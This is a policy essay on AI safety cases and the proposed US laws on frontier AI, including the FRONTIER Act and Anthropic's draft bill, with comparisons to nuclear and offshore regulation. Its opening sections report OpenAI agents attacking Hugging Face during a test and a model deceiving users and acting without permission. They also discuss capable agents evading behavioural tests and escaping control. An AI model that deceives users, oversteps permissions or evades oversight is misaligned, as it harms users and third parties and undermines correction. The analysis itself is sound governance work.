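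In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, which supports the part of the argument that says testing can be dangerous. But the incident complicates another part, because it was also informative and led OpenAI to tighten its isolation and monitoring. Cohen and colleagues could answer that their argument is about more capable agents, which would not have let themselves be caught.

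According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI takes a similar position on a related question. It says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". This position also puts the burden of proof on the developer. The main disagreement is over whether any evidence could meet that burden.

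Cohen and colleagues make a strong case against relying on behavioural tests for very capable planning agents, though they do not prove that better evidence is impossible. Their objection is serious for anyone trying to write a long-term safety case now, because behavioural tests are still much of the evidence that developers have.

### What makes AI harder to predict than buried waste?

Four things make even a ten-year forecast for a frontier model harder than a million-year forecast for buried waste.

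An update can make a model less safe. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A ten-year safety case for GPT-6 Astra would have had to cover its successors too, and the first planned successor, if released, would have invalidated it within weeks.

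A model can become more dangerous when it gets new tools or users, even if the model itself doesn't change. For example, a model that can only answer questions about bank transfers poses different risks once a company lets it make them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts tools, permissions and the operating environment among the things that make a system a frontier system. Buhl and colleagues say it is virtually impossible to assess every risk separately when people can use a model for almost anything, and suggest that some safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead.

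*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that a group of models might cause a catastrophe together, or contribute to one indirectly through a long chain of events. For example, if five companies each sell an AI agent that trades electricity, each agent may be safe when its maker tests it, but together they might all sell at the same moment and destabilise the market. No maker can test the others' agents, let alone the ones that competitors will release in 2032.

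A developer cannot recall published weights, and Clymer and colleagues treat secure weights as a precondition for both control and trustworthiness arguments. A developer who releases weights therefore has to rely on an inability argument, which means showing that the model will remain too weak to cause a catastrophe even after other people improve it.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of a dangerous skill, and experts think the danger starts at 50%. If better techniques add eight points a year, the model will pass 50% before the end of its fourth year. A developer that still controlled the weights could withdraw the model in year three, but one that had published them could only warn people. The threshold for danger might also rise as people repair weak software and improve other defences, but the developer would have to argue for that too.

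The safeguards on a model also need constant upkeep, unlike a copper canister. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A developer whose 50-year safety case depended on monitoring would have to explain who would pay for it if the company failed. The developer also could not treat society as unchanging, as the Yucca Mountain rules do, because the hazard depends on how people use the model.

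### Are AI safety cases leaving out most of the system's life?

Feakins and colleagues criticise after-the-fact testing, and they also think that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name from other industries but not much of the method. In their view, a safety case should cover early choices, such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that performs better but hides the model's reasoning, and developers should maintain it until they retire the system.

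They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. They object to splitting a model's life into separate safety cases, such as one for early training, because decisions at one stage affect the next. They think a good safety culture matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, and reject a suggestion that it matters mainly for weaker systems.

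Much of this criticism is convincing, since a late safety case has the same weakness for a model as for an oil platform. OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases during training moves towards what Feakins and colleagues want, but it separates training from deployment, which is the kind of split they criticise.

However, their comparison with aircraft engines is limited. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave when a bird hits it, but an AI developer usually has to train and test a model to find out how a change in the training data will affect its behaviour. Better records of earlier decisions would still help investigators find the cause of a failure and show reviewers which risks the developer had considered, but they would not remove the need for testing or solve its statistical problems.

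Some AI researchers doubt the value of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His argument resembles Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which an independent team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is a fair point about their history but a weak reason not to try both.

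### Would a short safety case that expires be enough?

A developer could avoid long forecasts by making a safety case that covers only six months and then renewing it. Under the scheme Clymer and colleagues propose, a developer needs a new assessment to extend its deployment window. They also want auditors to watch for evidence against the case and withdraw approval at once if they find it.

For example, a regulator might approve a model for use from January to June, on condition that the developer keeps the weights secure, gives the model no new tools, and reports any method that gets round the safeguards. If someone finds such a method in March, the approval is suspended until the developer has dealt with it. In June the developer has to make the safety case again, using what it learned from real use, or switch the model off.

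An expiring safety case suits companies that often replace a model within a year. The nearest existing practice is probably the six-monthly update to the model report under the EU code. But a model covered by that report stays on sale unless someone acts to remove it, whereas a developer with an expiring case would have to renew the case or withdraw the model.

An expiring case still leaves several things uncovered:

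- A catastrophe can happen within the six months. A short window reduces how much the developer has to predict, but it does not make an irreversible event reversible.
- Some harm outlasts the model. If the model writes software with a hidden flaw in March and the developer retires the model in June, the flaw may stay in a hospital's computers for ten years.
- People may come to depend on the model. By the tenth renewal, thousands of companies might be unable to work without it, and a regulator would find it very hard to refuse.
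- Nobody adds up the total. If each six-month case accepted a risk of 0.05%, every one of them would look safe, but 200 in a row would still bring the risk over a century to about 9.5%.

A regulator could deal with the last problem by limiting the total risk from all developers over many years and dividing that limit among them. It could reduce customers' dependence on a model by requiring them to practise working without it. Harm that outlasts the model needs monitoring closer to the 15-year follow-up for gene therapy, with someone responsible for tracing and repairing what the model left behind.

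An approval's expiry doesn't stop people from using copies of weights that have already been published, so a regulator would have to ask for the long-term safety case before release. A developer could probably make that case for a model far too weak to be dangerous. For a model near the frontier, the developer would have to predict what people will be able to do with it for as long as copies exist.

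## Which proposed laws would require one, and should they?

None of the main federal proposals on frontier AI would require a long-term safety case. They would give the government or outside reviewers more access to the most capable models, and some would let the government stop a release, but mostly for immediate dangers. The only current federal bill that would require a safety case by name seems to be the SELF DRIVE Act, which covers automated driving.

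With present methods, requiring developers to prove decades of safety would amount to banning frontier models. It is easier to defend requiring a safety case that covers a short period and must be kept renewed, with a longer period for developers who want to publish a model's weights.

### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The strictest duties in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

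Such a company would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the company's safeguards, including those on models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months to the company and a new under secretary for AI security. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will deal with any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that response is enough. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report it within seven days.

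This resembles keeping a safety case up to date, except that the verifier writes the argument and the company responds to it. The verifier would also have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and none of the state laws requires anyone outside the company to do that. But a company could release a model without waiting for the verifier's report.

Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $40 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass, even if the company had turned down a $50 million safeguard that would halve the risk. Under the British ALARP test, the company would have to add the safeguard.

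The bill doesn't specify a period for this comparison, and the result can depend on the period. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that brings $5 billion of benefits in each of its first two years, before better models replace it. From year three, improved tools create a 0.5% chance each year that someone with a copy will cause a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. Over two years, the benefits are $10 billion and the risk is close to zero, but over ten years the benefits are the same and the expected loss is about $40 billion. The under secretary could specify a period by regulation, because the bill requires the department to set minimum standards for assessments.

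If a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, it recommends changes. The company must reply, but the bill does not clearly require it to make those changes. The department's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. That requirement might close the gap, but it may apply only to the verifiers.

### Which of its powers depend on "imminent" danger?

The bill would let the Commerce secretary stop a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

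| Power or duty in the FRONTIER Act | Does it need an imminent risk? |
|---|---|
| The secretary's order to suspend or restrict a model | Yes |
| The verifier's duty to alert the secretary within 72 hours | Yes |
| Regular assessments and recommended changes | No |
| Extra assessments at the under secretary's request | No |
| Fines for failing to register, report or hire a verifier | No |

A verifier could therefore warn about a danger ten years away, but the secretary could not use the emergency power to stop a release over that danger.

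The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A court would probably take this to mean a risk of harm that could happen soon, because the term being defined includes the word "imminent", the section's title refers to emergency orders, and the time limits are short. Read literally, though, the definition could also cover harm ten years away, since the risk of that harm can be present today, just as a smoker has a present risk of a later cancer.

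The gap matters most for published weights. When a company publishes them, the danger may still be several years off, in which case the secretary has no ground to act. By the time it is imminent, thousands of people may have copies. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a stranger who downloaded the model years earlier.

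The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent a repeat of the June export-control directive if officials gave such a risk as their reason. The clause does not mention distant risks, so officials worried about one might still try to use an older law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

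### Would any bill make developers wait for a review?

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November, MeriTalk reports. Developers would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

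The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

For example, if a developer submitted a model on 1 March 2028, the NSA would have until 30 April to review it. If the review was still unfinished on 1 May, the developer could go ahead, even if the tests so far looked bad. This stops an understaffed agency from blocking a product by doing nothing, but it also means that the models that are hardest to assess are the most likely to escape review. Britain's offshore rules have the opposite default, because a platform cannot start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

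Gottheimer argues in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the bill's checks would let the country "safely deploy AI" without stopping it. The review would be a real authorisation until the deadline passed, but the agency would have to find the danger itself.

Other bills also give the government early access:

- U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), by the Democratic senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine at no less than $100,000 for each day that a company fails to comply while the model remains available.
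- A separate proposal would give a new AI Safety Board access for 45 days before release.
- S. 2938, an older U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and the ban would also cover open-source releases.

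A longer access period helps only if the reviewer can act on the results. If nobody has the power to stop a release, a developer could cooperate fully for 45 days, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day.

### What did the Senate negotiators and Anthropic propose?

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. The draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in court.

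An aide and a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) said that under the senators' proposal, the Commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Of the four main proposals, this one comes closest to requiring a developer to argue that its model is safe. But the developer would have to provide proof only when the secretary asked, and would have to show that its conduct was reasonable, not that its model was safe. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

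Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that the company shared with members of Congress. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* also describes a model that "imminently" risks such harm.

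The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, since the government halted two of its models in June without going to court. Still, a good argument for the rule is that a judge would see the evidence and the company could answer it. But a judge who had to find near-term danger could not act on a forecast that a model would become dangerous in four years.

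| Proposal | Who reviews? | What must the developer show? | Who can block a model, and why? | What if the reviewer is late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | That its safeguards are adequate, when the verifier assesses them | The Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Release does not wait for the review |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | No safety argument, but it must give access and information | The NSA, in effect, for cyber or weapons dangers | The developer can release the model |
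| Senate negotiators' draft | Government auditors | Reasonable precautions, on request | The government, for models it judges unsafe | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Test results and a safety plan | A federal judge, for a near-term catastrophic risk | Unclear |

### What did the November elections change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump can still veto a bill, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

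Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. None of the proposals described here appears to have become law by early December. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, when Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

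Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November she released a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It is unclear whether the new version will keep the imminence test.

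Senator Maria Cantwell, who could become chair of the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits to confirm that a developer meets federal standards before it releases a model. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan, which she published in October. If a failed audit blocked the release, the plan would be much closer to authorisation than the FRONTIER Act is.

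Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would limit the damage from an accident but would not require anyone to show beforehand that an accident is unlikely.

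The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A ban on superintelligence is stricter than requiring a safety case, because developers could not release it whatever evidence of safety they had.

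### What have researchers proposed?

Academic proposals come closer than the bills to requiring a safety case. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licences as one way to enforce them. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below acceptable levels.

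Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest AI projects be required to get approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. The first approval is meant to address dangers that appear before release, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model escaping during training.

A safety case before training has to rely on forecasts, because the model does not exist yet. Suppose a developer plans a training run ten times as large as its last one. It could train several small models, measure how their dangerous skills grow with size and predict those of the large one. It could also show how it will protect the weights, and commit to pausing for tests when the run is a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. If the model scored well above the forecast at any of these points, the developer would lose permission to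 continue training until it explained why.

Starting early would be more useful than a single review at the end, as with an oil platform. But the forecast could miss a skill that appears only in larger models, and tests during training can also miss it if nobody thinks to look for it.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly, but that better testing and experience with lighter rules could help. A drug is a fairly well-defined product, and the FDA usually knows which patients will take it. With a frontier model, it is hard to say what the product is, because other companies modify it and build it into their own systems.

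### What is the case for a statutory duty?

The developer holds most of the evidence. It knows what data it used, which tests it dropped and what its staff worry about. An outsider with 30 days of access can test the model but may not know which questions to ask. A right to inspect documents and interview staff, which opponents could propose instead of a safety case, would help, but investigators would still have to assemble the argument themselves, and a developer could wait for them to find the weak points.

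Some harm may also be impossible to undo. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that ten House members from both parties made this argument in a letter to their leaders. If a released model helps someone start a pandemic, recalling the model will not stop the disease. Critics answer that delay can cause irreversible harm too, because a patient may die before a model helps find a cure. This objection is serious for a model with large medical benefits, but it is weaker against a review of a few weeks, particularly if an older model can do much of the same work.

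Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling very capable AI. *Fortune* reported a year later that the research team had never received it. In September a coalition of advocacy groups told senators in a letter published by ARI (2026) that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". One reply is that Congress could make companies keep their promises without prescribing what to promise. California does this, but a developer there can still weaken its framework, so the strength of a binding promise depends on the rules for changing it.

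### What are the objections?

*Nobody may be able to meet the duty.* This seems right at present for a frontier model over several decades. A law that required such proof would either stop every release or encourage regulators to accept bad arguments. Supporters could reply that the public should not have to bear the risk of a product that nobody can show is safe. That is a coherent argument for a ban, and legislators who hold it should say openly that they want one. The objection is much weaker against requiring a safety case that covers six months, for a model that the developer can switch off.

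*Regulators lack the expertise.* Reviewing Finland's waste repository took 250 person-years, and a regulator would need about 1,500 people to do that much work in 60 days. A review of an AI model could be much smaller, and reviews of later versions could reuse earlier work. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would also bring in private experts. But a company that pays its verifier can probably influence it, so the regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor report.

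*Large companies would gain.* A $20 million safety case adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to a $100 million one. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also worries that audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to ArcaMax. Exempting smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does from its strictest duties, only partly solves the problem, because a small company can build a dangerous model. A long-term duty on published weights would also fall most heavily on developers who give their models away, some of whom are the main competitors of the largest companies with closed models.

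*Development would move abroad.* A developer could train its model in a country with weaker rules. Congress could still apply the duty to any company that offers a model in the United States, as the EU does in its own market, and few large developers would want to lose American customers. That would not cover a foreign company that used its model only internally or published the weights abroad. The objection is strongest in those cases, where the government would need agreements with other countries.

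*Free-speech law may limit licensing.* American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing for encryption source code was such a rule, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. The government could argue that it is regulating what a model does, not what it expresses. Another appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2001, when it upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs.

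Procedure could decide whether these laws survive a court challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court ruling. If a court applied that rule to AI models, it would conflict directly with a safety case requirement, which puts the burden on the developer. Anthropic's draft would be easier to defend, because it requires the government to persuade a judge first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional.

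### What would a statute have to specify?

A law that only required developers to "ensure long-term safety" would leave the hardest decisions to the developer. A workable duty would have to settle at least six matters:

| Matter | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Mass casualties or very large damage, including harm that builds up over many incidents |
| Horizon | Six months if the developer runs the model itself, and ten years if it publishes the weights |
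| Standard of proof | A reasonable expectation that the chance of such harm stays below a figure set by law |
| Judge | A public regulator that can refuse, with evaluators whom the developer does not choose |
| Triggers for review | Retraining, new tools, a serious incident, or a new way round the safeguards |
| Withdrawal | The regulator can suspend permission at once, and a court reviews the decision within days |

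The ten-year horizon would still allow some releases of weights. If the danger threshold is 50%, as in the earlier example, a small model that scores 2% and gains three points a year would reach only 32% after ten years. A regulator might allow its release if the developer had good evidence for the yearly rate. At six points a year, the model would pass 50% soon after year eight, and the developer would have to keep control of the weights.

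The statute would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. It could let a developer deploy a model it can still switch off, but treat a missed deadline as a refusal if the developer wants to publish the weights. Late decisions would then delay some useful models, but they would not allow a release that nobody could reverse.

Congress could also require developers who publish a model's weights to pay into a fund for tracing and repairing later harm, similar to the payment required for stored carbon dioxide.

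Choosing the permitted chance of disaster would probably be the hardest part because, as with nuclear power, the decision is political. If Congress did not set a figure, the regulator would have to, or each developer would choose its own.
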